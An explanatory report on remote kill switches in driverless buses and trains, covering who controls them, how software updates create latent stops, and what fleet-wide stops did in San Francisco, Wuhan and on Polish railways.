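# Remote kill switches in driverless buses and trains: how they work, who controls them and how software updates can compromise them

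## What is a remote kill switch in a driverless bus or train?

A remote kill switch is any means by which someone outside a vehicle can stop it or keep it from moving. In a driverless bus or train, it is primarily a safety device, because there may be nobody on board who can take over when something goes wrong. But whoever controls it, or breaks into it, may be able to halt every vehicle on a network. The switch can be a button in a control room or remote access granted for a different purpose, such as repairing software.

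On 24 June 2026, the twelve-seat electric shuttle on line 301 in Tampere, Finland, began to run without a safety driver, an employee who sat on board ready to take the controls. The shuttle stops by itself when its sensors detect an obstacle. Staff in a remote centre watch it in real time and can intervene, as Tamminen wrote in *Driverless robot bus* (2026). They can drive it from the control centre (teleoperation), according to Hanß in *Tampere advances remote-controlled autonomous mobility through metaCCAZE*. Anyone with this control can also stop the shuttle remotely.

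The shuttle's maker might also be able to send new software to its battery controller over the mobile network. This is hypothetical for the Tampere shuttle, but tests on some ordinary Oslo buses, which have drivers, found that the Chinese maker Yutong can reach their battery and power controls this way and could in theory stop them, Newsday reported. A shuttle that both the control room and the maker could stop remotely would have two kill switches.

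The control room has a *designed stop*, a remote stop that engineers built and documented as a safety function. The factory has a *latent stop*, an ability to disable the vehicle that comes as a by-product of other access. Somebody has decided who may use a designed stop, how the vehicle comes to rest and how it starts again, but quite possibly nobody has decided these things for a latent stop. Latent stops are also harder to find, because a buyer can look up designed stops in the manual but has to trace every outside connection to discover latent ones. Software carries out most designed stops on a driverless bus, so a person who can replace that software may be able to switch the designed stop off.

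### Four different actions

People use "kill switch" for at least four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

An *emergency stop* is immediate strong braking to a standstill. The Tampere shuttle has a button for it in the cabin, according to *Robot bus*, a page from Nysse, the city's public transport service. In Gothenburg on 25 May 2026, a self-driving bus with a safety driver on board braked automatically from 27 km/h to a halt in 2.84 seconds, and a tram about 12 metres behind ran into it, according to The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*. The bus's average deceleration was therefore about 2.6 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Nobody outside the bus triggered the braking, but a remote emergency stop would pose the same risk to traffic behind.

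A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is a controlled stop that the driving system carries out in the safest place it can reach. A person outside the vehicle may request it, but the driving system still has to find a stopping place, such as a lay-by, and steer there. The manoeuvre is therefore gentler than an emergency stop, but less useful when the driving system itself has gone wrong.

*Immobilisation* keeps a stationary vehicle from moving again but does not brake a moving one. It leaves an obstacle on the road that no driver can move. This happened by accident in San Francisco in July 2026, when several Waymo robotaxis (taxis with no driver) ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and tow trucks had to remove them, according to Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026).

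The last action is *suspension of a whole fleet*. This can mean ordering every vehicle to finish its current trip and return to the depot, or immobilising them all at once. The US cyber security agency CISA describes a hostile version in its *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide*, in which a criminal creates a privileged account in a fleet's anti-theft system and marks all the vehicles as stolen. This is a planning scenario, not a reported incident. In it, the controls on who may hold such an account fail, so the defence is to restrict those accounts and check any order that covers the entire fleet.

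| Action | How fast it works | How easily staff can reverse it | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Seconds | Easily, after a check of vehicle and passengers | Usually one |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Seconds to minutes, depending on the nearest safe place | Easily, once the cause has gone | Usually one, but many if they share a fault |
| Immobilisation | At once, on a vehicle already at rest | By remote release if the link works, otherwise by technician or tow truck | One, or any number on the same system |
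| Suspension of a fleet | At once, or over hours if vehicles finish their trips | Slowly if each vehicle needs a visit or a new permit | All |

### Levels and grades of automation

The usual automation scale for road vehicles comes from SAE, an engineering society, and runs from 0 to 5. Driverless buses are level 4, which means they need no human to step in as long as they stay within the area and conditions set for them, as Browning explains in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* (2026). The level describes only the driving system, so a level 4 vehicle can still have staff on board, as do the five Luxembourg cars in Browning's article, which each carry a trained safety operator. The Tampere shuttle, an Ohmio Lift, is an example in passenger service. The project planned its driverless phase as level 4, according to the German science news service idw.

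Railways classify trains by grade of automation. At grade 3, the train runs without a driver in the cab, but an attendant on board can operate the doors and drive the train if the automatic system fails. London's Docklands Light Railway runs this way. Grade 4 is unattended operation, which needs no staff on the train. The Riyadh Metro, with six lines and 176 km of track, is the longest system of this kind in Gulf News' *List* of driverless metros.

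The difference between the two grades matters once a train has stopped, because an attendant can walk through the carriages, find out what happened and perhaps drive on to the next station. On an unattended train, the control centre has to do all of this remotely or send someone down the track.

### The parts and the parties

A modern bus contains many *control units*, small computers that each run one function such as braking, doors or the battery. Each unit has *firmware*, stored software that directly runs its hardware. A *telematics unit* connects the vehicle to the mobile network. An *over-the-air update* is new vehicle software sent through that wireless link instead of installed by a technician with a cable.

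The latent stop needs no special equipment. The maker's server sends an update, the telematics unit receives it, the vehicle's internal network passes it on, and the battery's control unit installs it. That unit controls whether the battery can supply current to the motor, so an electric bus cannot move if the new firmware keeps the battery disconnected.

Owners cannot simply disconnect a vehicle to remove the possibility of a remote stop, because the same connection delivers its software updates. CISA tells owners to install recommended updates regularly, since autonomous vehicles need frequent ones to stay secure. Robotaxi companies run their cars as centralised fleets, monitoring them continuously and improving them through software updates, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*.

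Four parties are involved, as the bus project in Stavanger, Norway, shows. The *vendor* makes the vehicle or its driving system and normally signs the software, attaching a digital proof of origin that the vehicle can check before installing it. In Stavanger, several companies share this role. Karsan of Turkey builds the e-ATAK bus, ADASTEC supplies the driving software and Applied Autonomy supplies xFlow, the system for supervising the bus from a control centre, as Sustainable Bus reported. The *operator*, Vy, runs the service from day to day. The *transit authority*, Kolumbus, plans and buys it. The *government agency*, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, issues a permit for each deployment after reviewing its risk assessments and operating procedures, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*.

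Normally, the vendor controls what software the vehicle runs, and the operator would send everyday stop orders from its control desk. The transit authority can use its contract to demand certain safeguards or call off the service, but it does not usually have a stop button of its own. The agency that issues the driving permit can also stop a vehicle, without a radio link, by withdrawing the permit. The Swedish road authorities did this after the Gothenburg collision, and the transit authority Västtrafik later gave up the city-centre part of the pilot, as Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports.

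The Stavanger bus also needs permission from the control centre before it changes lanes or overtakes, according to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). The Tampere shuttle had a similar arrangement with its safety driver. Tampere University (2025) told passengers that the shuttle would stop at an obstacle, drive around it or ask for authorisation. Under such a rule, a control centre that stops answering can hold up a bus behind a badly parked van without sending a stop order.

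### Two opposite failures

A remote stop can fail by not working when it is needed, for example if the control room sees smoke in the cabin and the stop order never arrives. It can also fail by stopping the vehicle without a legitimate order, because of an intruder, a faulty update or a vendor acting against its customer. Norway's National Security Authority takes this second possibility seriously for ordinary city buses, considering both a cyberattack and a supplier with an interest in stopping the buses, as Viseth reported in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (2026). Linda Kristine Tang, a senior adviser at the authority, pointed out that buses meant for an evacuation have to run on the day people need them.

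Making a kill switch more certain to stop a vehicle when needed often makes unwanted stops more likely, and vice versa. The clearest example is a lost connection. If a bus stops whenever it loses contact with the control room, it can't keep driving without remote control, but any network outage or deliberate interference with the network will stop it. If it keeps driving, an outage won't stop it, but the control room can't stop it while the connection is down. Railways mostly chose stopping long ago, using brakes that apply when their control circuit loses power. An unexpected stop is less dangerous for a train on its own track than for a bus in a tunnel with lorries behind it.

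The same conflict arises in deciding how many people must agree to a stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two control rooms has a 1% chance of being out of contact when a stop is needed, and a 1% chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year. If either room can stop the bus alone, a necessary stop fails only when both are out of contact, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But the chance that an intruder gains the power to stop the bus is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%. If both rooms must agree, the chance that a necessary stop fails rises to just under 2%, while the chance that an intruder can stop the bus falls to 0.01%.

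Adding a third room can reduce the trade-off. If any two of the three rooms must agree to order a stop, each risk is about 0.03%, which is slightly worse than the 0.01% but far better than the 2% that two rooms give. These figures assume that the rooms fail independently. If all three run the same vendor's software, one corrupted update could take over all of them, and the third room adds very little protection.

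The seriousness of a missed or forged stop depends partly on how many vehicles one switch controls. A missed stop usually affects a single vehicle, which still has its own obstacle detection and perhaps a button in the cabin, while a forged stop could affect the whole fleet. Companies have a financial incentive to put more vehicles under one switch. Applied Autonomy's chief executive, Olav Madland, told Sustainable Bus that xFlow lets one remote operator oversee several vehicles, and presented this as the way to make autonomous buses profitable.

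### How far driverless buses and trains had come by late 2026

Driverless metros have run since 1981, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Automated mobility* (2026). Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that there were 1,686 km of grade 4 lines in 2023, about 9% of the world's metro length. The French transport company RATP Dev more recently counted over 2,300 km, according to Railway PRO's *Study*.

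Buses are nowhere near this. The Tampere shuttle covers a 1.2 km route at no more than 25 km/h, and the operator's contract ran only to 15 November 2026, according to the City of Tampere's *Autonomous transport trial now starts with a charge* (2025). Stavanger's bus, which is 8.3 metres long and has room for up to 52 passengers, is a bigger step. The roads administration approved it for service without a safety driver in 2026, with a start planned for late July. A host would stay on board to help passengers. Tu.no called it the first in Europe, which is true only if you exclude small shuttles like Tampere's, which was already running a month earlier. In June the Stavanger project still had one vehicle.

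Elsewhere, "driverless" vehicles often still have somebody on board. Atlanta's new shuttles always carry an attendant who can take manual control, according to WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026). Three automated buses in Cambridge, England, keep a person in the driving seat because British law still requires one, Wolmar writes in *The useless bus* (2026). He doubts that the savings on drivers will ever cover the sensors and the remote staff. Japan plans to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). A Berlin start-up's converted cars already drive without safety drivers in Tallinn and are due to serve on-demand bus pilots in two German states, Kugoth writes in *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (2026).

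Most of the evidence about disabling a bus remotely comes from buses with drivers, because so few driverless buses are on the road. Ruter, the Oslo transit authority, has more than 300 Chinese-made electric buses in service, according to Viseth, while Stavanger has one driverless vehicle. Findings about telematics units and battery controls probably carry over fairly well, since an electric bus needs a battery controller with or without a driver. Findings about what happens after the bus stops carry over much less well, because a driver whose bus loses power can try to roll it to the kerb, open the doors by hand and tell passengers what is going on.

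## What happens to passengers and traffic when a driverless vehicle is stopped remotely?

Sudden braking can injure people inside an automated vehicle, and a bus that stops in the wrong place can endanger people outside it. Automated vehicles still generally respond to trouble by stopping, on the assumption that a stationary vehicle can do little harm. The evidence on injuries comes from London buses with drivers and from a small shuttle with a safety operator on board, while the evidence on many vehicles stopping at once comes from robotaxis. Nobody is known to have ordered the robotaxi stops through a kill switch, but a deliberate fleet stop would have much the same effect on the street.

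### How hard a bus can brake

A vehicle that brakes at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* stops after a distance *d* = *v*²/(2*a*) and a time *t* = *v*/*a*. A bus travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) stops in about 51 m and 9 seconds with gentle braking at 1.2 m/s², or about 12 m and 2 seconds with hard braking at 5 m/s².

Published limits for standing passengers are close to the gentle figure. *Bus Safety Standard* (Dodd, Knight and colleagues, 2022), a study for Transport for London, reviewed the experiments behind them. In one, 22 people stood on a treadmill with their feet together and nothing to hold, and could only just keep their balance at 0.45 to 0.6 m/s². A handgrip raises the limit to about 1.5 m/s². Rail research suggests a limit of 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² for standing passengers. It also found that seated passengers start to come off their seats at 2.45 m/s², or at 1.4 m/s² if they sit sideways.

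Real passengers seem sturdier than that. In an early set of recordings from London buses, only about 6% of falls happened during braking at 1 to 2 m/s², and almost three quarters happened at 5 m/s² or more. Injuries were spread more evenly in the larger set that Dodd and colleagues then assembled, though 45% still occurred between 6 and 8 m/s². So 1.2 m/s² is a cautious choice, while 5 m/s² is well into the range where people get hurt. Posture also matters a great deal. In the newer recordings, which only include incidents where somebody fell, 2.8% of properly seated passengers were injured, compared with 13.4% of those standing.

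How suddenly the brakes come on also matters. In another experiment in the review, ten volunteers were accelerated at 1 m/s². When the acceleration built up over a full second, 65% kept their balance, but when it built up in a tenth of a second, only 2.5% did. People need about a second to take a steadying step. Giving them that time takes little extra road. If the bus at 40 km/h builds up to braking at 1.2 m/s² over 1.2 seconds, it travels less than 7 m further before stopping.

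Dodd and colleagues concluded that automatic emergency braking on London buses should brake as hard as possible, because the pedestrians saved outnumber the passengers harmed. Earlier work by TRL, the transport research company that also produced the 2022 study, found that the added danger to passengers comes almost entirely from false activations, when the bus brakes when there is no hazard. London's specification therefore allows no more than one false activation per 600,000 km.

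A mistaken or forged remote emergency stop also counts as a false activation. If one reached 300 buses at once, it would cause as many false activations in a couple of seconds as are allowed over 180 million km of driving. Even a genuine remote order will rarely save a pedestrian, because the bus's own sensors should react sooner than a person watching a screen, so there is a good case for making gentle braking the normal response to a remote order.

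Gentle braking also gives the traffic behind more room to stop. Suppose a car follows the bus 10 m behind at the same 40 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the bus brakes at 5 m/s², the driver then has less than 6 m to stop, which is too short for any ordinary car. If the bus brakes at 1.2 m/s², the driver has about 45 m and needs only light braking. The tram driver in Gothenburg faced a similar problem.

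### A fall at 11 km/h in Columbus, Ohio

A sudden stop can injure someone even at low speed. On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle built by the French company EasyMile had just pulled away from a stop in Columbus with two passengers and a safety operator on board when it braked suddenly at 7.1 miles per hour (about 11 km/h). Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that a 44-year-old woman fell from her seat, and Duncan (2020) reported that the braking threw the operator across the cabin.

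Smart Columbus (2020), the city's transport technology programme, found in its review that a slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop. Nobody outside the shuttle had sent a command. EasyMile called the stop the safest response, which is right by the logic of its software, but a vehicle braking at, say, 5 m/s² from that speed stops in 1 m and about 0.6 seconds, before anyone can take a step to steady themselves.

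The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the shuttles could still drive on public roads without passengers. In May, NHTSA said service could resume if the shuttles had seat belts, signs and audio warnings about sudden stops, and if operators were trained to remind passengers to hold on. Smart Columbus was working on adjustments that would reduce sudden stops but "not entirely prevent" them.

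Most of these measures protect passengers during a sudden stop but do little to make one less likely. That may be enough for a small shuttle where everyone sits. On a city bus, seat belts can't protect standing passengers, and a driverless bus has no operator to give the reminder.

### San Francisco, December 2025

When many vehicles stop at once, they affect far more people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 p.m. it received far more requests than usual and answered them more slowly. Some cars stood at junctions until an assistant answered.

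Accounts differ on how many robotaxis stalled. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report more than 1,500. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The figure of more than 1,500 therefore almost certainly counts stops, not cars, including repeated stops by the same car and some in ordinary traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

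At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and KQED found that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in front of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City buses also got stuck behind the cars, a city supervisor said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

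More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis had blocked one another, so a crew might need to free a particular car before the next could move.

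The cars were mostly in working order, but Waymo had too few remote operators to handle their requests for help. It had 70 for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. That ratio works when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there.

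### Wuhan, March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, looks more like a fleet-wide kill switch, because the cars halted at nearly the same time. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the first cars stalled at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) wrote that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

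Passenger Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. The doors worked, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Lorries were speeding past on both sides, and the system kept disconnecting his emergency calls (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Another passenger reached an agent in under 20 seconds, opened the door and walked away (FintecDaily, 2026, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*).

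The cause remains uncertain. Police spoke only of a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) states this as fact and adds that the lost connection made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had still not published an explanation by September, according to FintecDaily. Either a lost connection or a fault on the servers themselves could explain why the cars stopped suddenly and simultaneously.

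Police, transport officials and company staff had to go out to the cars, and the 凤凰网 commentary credits traffic police with rescuing a passenger from an elevated road. Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. In July, most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The service returned in August, at first only in outer districts. China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

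### What carries over to buses

A stopped bus is a bigger problem than a stopped robotaxi. It takes up more road, may carry dozens of people, some of them standing, and needs a heavy recovery truck. But a bus follows a fixed route, so its operator can choose safe stopping places in advance, and the route already has bus stops. If one person watches several buses, the staffing problem is almost the same as with robotaxis.

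Recovery time depends mostly on whether the vehicles can still drive. In San Francisco, about 4% of the long stops ended in a manual retrieval. At that rate, crews would have to retrieve 12 out of 300 stopped buses. A city with five heavy recovery trucks, each moving one bus an hour, would finish in under three hours. If a faulty update disabled all 300 buses, the same trucks would need 60 hours.

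A long wait can also leave a working vehicle unable to drive, as happened to the Waymos that ran out of battery in July 2026. An electric bus also uses its batteries for heating and lights while it waits.

### Where a stop is itself dangerous

The elevated road in Wuhan had no safe place for passengers to stand. A long bridge has the same problem, and a tunnel is worse if there is a fire, because smoke collects in it and rescuers have few ways in. In the Baku metro fire of 1995, a burning train stopped between two stations and nearly 300 people died, most of them from the smoke. Metro operators therefore generally try to run a burning train to the next station, where passengers can step onto a platform and firefighters can reach them. On many metros, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts staff, but the train keeps going until it reaches a platform. The train still has to stop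 at once if it has derailed or something is blocking the track.

The right response to a smoke alarm on a bus depends on where the bus is. If the bus is on fire in an open street, it should pull over straight away, open its doors and let everyone out. In a road tunnel, it should drive out if it can.

No single braking rate is safe everywhere, because a bus stopped near a level crossing may come to rest on the rails. For example, a bus 8.3 m long, like Stavanger's, might approach a crossing 10 m wide at 40 km/h. If the stop order arrives as the front of the bus reaches the crossing, hard braking leaves the bus on the rails, while gentle braking carries it about 33 m clear. If the order arrives 40 m before the crossing, hard braking stops the bus well short, while gentle braking leaves it on the rails. For each braking rate, there is a different stretch of road, about 18 m long, where a stop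 order would leave the bus in the path of a train. The braking system therefore needs the crossing's location to select a safe rate.

San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion there because it feared that stalled vehicles would block its trolley lines and buses. California Public Utilities Commission staff ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the protest fell outside the grounds their procedure allows. They asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August 2026.

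Some places become dangerous only for a few hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic. During a fire or an evacuation, an ordinary side street may be the only way in for an ambulance. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments wanted to feed their "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at a hearing in March 2026.

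### What a remote stop needs

The control room needs at least three stop commands of increasing urgency: end the trip at the next bus stop, pull over at the nearest safe place, and brake immediately. Reaching the next bus stop usually takes little time. If stops are 400 m apart, a bus moving at 40 km/h is never more than 36 seconds from one. Immediate braking makes sense when continuing to drive is more dangerous than stopping suddenly, for instance when a passenger is trapped in a door or the bus is steering erratically.

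The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into types and sets requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Both can leave a bus standing in traffic, so an operator should ask for more than these. It can mark tunnels, crossings, bridges and fire station exits on the route map as places where the bus should not stop, and add temporary ones when the emergency services report them. But a ban on stopping can also prevent a necessary stop, especially if the map is wrong. The control room therefore needs a way to override the ban, and a bus that can no longer steer has to brake wherever it is.

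The doors and intercom need a power supply that survives the fault that stopped the bus, and passengers must be able to open the doors by hand. Lu's case shows that working doors are not enough, because somebody has to tell passengers whether it is safer to get out. This requires enough staff to answer calls. If 300 buses stop, one passenger calls from each and ten staff spend three minutes on every call, the last caller waits about an hour and a half. A recorded announcement can cover the first few minutes. Emergency crews need a separate line, which California has required since July 2026, with a human answering within 30 seconds.

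A bus should not set off by itself as soon as its connection returns, because a passenger may be lying on the floor or climbing out into the road. Someone should first check the cabin, the doors, the surroundings and the reason for the stop. But if every bus has to wait for that full check, a queue will form as it did in San Francisco. One option is to let a bus that can detect its surroundings move slowly to the kerb after a quick camera check, and leave the full check until it is out of the traffic. After a fleet stop, the control room should begin with the buses that are blocking emergency routes or other buses.

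## How does a driverless train stop on command?

Most trains need a continuous electric current or steady air pressure to keep their brakes off, and a driverless metro train also needs continuous permission to move. The train stops if it loses any of these. It is therefore very unlikely to fail to stop when ordered, but an unwanted stop can be easy to cause. The main examples of failures and false orders come from Polish trains and American freight trains, all of which have drivers.

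### Brakes that need power to stay off

A typical passenger train has a wire loop that runs from one end to the other and back. While current flows round the loop, a valve in each carriage keeps the brakes off. The current passes through several switches and connections, including the emergency button, a switch controlled by the train's protection computer, and the couplings between carriages. If any of them opens, the current stops, a spring moves each valve, and compressed air from a tank under the carriage forces the brakes on. A deliberate order to stop therefore applies the brakes in the same way as a flat battery or a broken coupling.

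Each carriage stores the energy it needs to brake, so the train can stop without a message or outside power. Engineers call this design fail-safe, but the loop only protects against faults that interrupt its current. If a damaged cable fed current into the loop from somewhere else, it could hold the brakes off after a switch had opened. Designers therefore usually break the circuit at two points at once and check that the switches move.

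Freight trains use an older version of the same idea, with air instead of current. A pipe full of compressed air runs along the train, and a fall in pressure applies the brakes on every car. A burst pipe therefore stops the train. If the pipe is blocked, however, the cars behind the blockage keep their pressure and the train may not stop.

### A brake that waits for a message

On long American freight trains, a radio device on the last car serves as a backup to the brake pipe. When the driver orders emergency braking, the device lets air out at the rear, so the pressure falls from both ends. Congress told the government in 1992 to require such devices (Federal Register, 1997). Unlike the pipe, the radio link triggers braking only when a message arrives.

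Both routes failed on 4 October 2018 near Granite Canyon, Wyoming. A Union Pacific train with 105 cars was gaining speed down a long hill, and its driver ordered emergency braking at 28 mph (45 km/h). According to the US accident investigator NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MGRCY04 with a Stationary Train* (2020), something was restricting the air between the ninth and tenth cars, so the fall in pressure didn't spread through the train. The radio order didn't reach the last car either, because the length of the train, the curves and the terrain interfered with the signal. The device at the front was built to repeat the order for only two minutes. About five minutes after the driver's order, the train hit a stationary one at about 55 mph (89 km/h), killing the driver and the conductor.

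US rules allowed the radio link to be down for 16 and a half minutes before the crew got a warning. At 45 km/h, a train covers about 12 km in that time. The regulator had once proposed checking the link every ten seconds, but manufacturers objected that this would soon drain the battery. After the crash, the NTSB recommended more frequent checks and an order that repeats until the rear device receives it. It also concluded that electronically controlled brakes, which receive orders through a cable and stop the train automatically if the cable breaks, would probably have prevented the accident.

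The radio link is still worth having as a second route. Seven weeks later, another train west of Cheyenne had a kinked air hose, and its crew stopped it by radio on the third attempt.

### From the control room to the wheels

A driverless metro has fail-safe brakes and a continuous link to trackside equipment. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) divides train control into three layers. *Automatic train supervision* manages the traffic, *automatic train operation* drives the train, and *automatic train protection* enforces the train's speed limit and the distance it may travel.

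Suppose a controller sees on camera that someone has climbed down onto the track. The details differ between systems, but a stop typically works like this:

1. The controller orders a stop for that stretch of line, and the supervision system passes the order to a safety computer beside the track.
2. This wayside computer, which follows every train in its area and decides how far each may go, withdraws permission from the approaching trains and sends them a stop order by radio.
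3. The protection computer on each train checks the order, shuts off the motors and opens the brake loop.
4. The brakes stay on until the controller has cleared the order and the wayside computer has issued new permission.

If the radio link fails, the trains still stop. A protection computer receives regular messages from the wayside and applies the brakes if none arrives for a few seconds. At 72 km/h, a five-second wait adds 100 m to the stopping distance.

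The link between the controller's desk and the wayside computer often lacks this protection. If a stop order is lost on that link, the trains keep running, because the equipment may have no other way to detect a person on the track. Many metros therefore have emergency buttons on the platforms, wired to the wayside equipment, and some have platform doors that keep people off the track.

### Permission, brakes and power

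A control room can withdraw a train's permission to move, order emergency braking or cut the traction power, with very different results. Take a metro train travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) with permission to run another 600 m. If the control room stops extending that permission, the train keeps its speed for 350 m, then brakes at a comfortable 0.8 m/s² over the last 250 m. It stops after about 43 seconds, and passengers may not notice anything unusual. With emergency braking at 1.3 m/s², it stops in about 154 m and 15 seconds.

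Cutting traction power stops the motors but doesn't necessarily apply the brakes. If drag slows the train by only 0.04 m/s², it could coast for 5 km on level track. The control room has to cut the power before passengers walk beside a live rail, but doing so affects every train on the same electrical section, shuts down most of their air conditioning and can strand them between stations. It is usually better to bring the other trains to platforms first, unless somebody is already in danger from the live rail.

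On mainline railways that use the radio-based version of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the wayside control centre can send an *unconditional emergency stop*, which makes the train brake at once, or a *conditional emergency stop*, which names a location. The conditional order applies only to a train that has not yet passed the location, and that train must stop there if it still can. This can keep trains off a damaged bridge without stranding one already on it. Most ETCS trains have drivers, but the onboard protection computer applies the brakes without waiting for them.

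### Why protection is separate from driving

The driving software on a metro has to keep to the timetable, save energy and stop the train with its doors in the right place. The protection software does much less. It can hold a train back or stop it, but can't speed it up. If a fault in the driving software takes the train up to 90 km/h where the limit is 70, the protection computer applies the brakes. The railway can therefore improve the driving software without proving again that the trains won't collide.

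Engineers express the difference as a *safety integrity level*, a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Train protection normally has level 4, which the European signalling standard EN 50129 sets at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in every 100 million to one billion hours. Automatic driving often has level 2 or lower, and level 2 allows 100 times as many dangerous failures per hour as level 4.

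A metro with 100 trains, each running 18 hours a day, accumulates about 657,000 train hours a year. At level 4, a given onboard protection function would be expected to fail dangerously once every 150 to 1,500 years across the fleet. Nobody can run a test for that long, so engineers have to justify the figure from the design and how carefully they developed it. For example, two computers may do the same calculation separately, with the brakes coming on if the results differ.

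The figure leaves out unnecessary stops and deliberate attacks, which both matter a lot for a kill switch. An unnecessary stop doesn't normally count as a dangerous failure, so a level 4 system could halt trains every day and still meet its target. The failure rate also covers only faults that happen by chance, but Athar and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause several failures together or send an order that looks genuine. Even a very reliable protection computer will carry out a forged stop order if it can't recognise the forgery.

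### False stops on Polish railways

Poland's *radio-stop* is an analogue radio signal that makes trains within range brake automatically. A driver or dispatcher who sees danger can stop nearby trains without first calling a control centre. But the receivers cannot properly check who sent the signal.

On the last weekend of August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped 20 trains in Poland and paralysed traffic for hours, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) gives a figure of nearly 100 trains, but this includes delayed ones, presumably some held behind the stopped trains. Police arrested two men in Białystok that Sunday, one of them a serving police officer. Reuters (2023) reported that more false signals stopped 25 trains in four regions two days later.

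The company that manages the network said passengers were in no danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Ireneusz Merchel, the company's head at the time, explained that the dispatcher and driver contact each other immediately and that the train moves off within minutes if the signal was false, Radio Kraków reported. This is fairly convincing for one train on open track, since the signalling keeps other trains away from it, but less so when someone chooses where the train stops. In April 2025, officers in Wrocław caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. ABW (2025), Poland's internal security agency, said he had risked a large-scale transport disaster.

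The same weakness had therefore still not been fixed well over a year after the first wave of stops. Replacing the system is slow because trains and control posts all need suitable radios. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, said that the network manager had begun replacing 500 old radio sets and would study a signal that is harder to imitate. But the manager can't switch off the analogue system until digital radio is running, and the ministry could not say when that would be.

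Digital radio was due to cover about 1,500 km of line by March 2026, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). The company expects it to reduce the risk of false alarms considerably. The main construction project covers about 13,800 km, so a large part of the network will not have digital radio for a long time.

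### False brake orders on American freight trains

The type of radio device that missed a brake order in Wyoming could also accept a false one. In July 2025, the US cyber security agency, CISA, disclosed that the rear device can't reliably verify where a brake order came from because its link to the front device has weak authentication. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* lists the weakness as CVE-2025-1727 and warns that it could lead to a sudden stop or brake failure. The weakness affects every version of a protocol that several manufacturers share. Siemens, one of them, had no software fix planned because the problem lies in the protocol.

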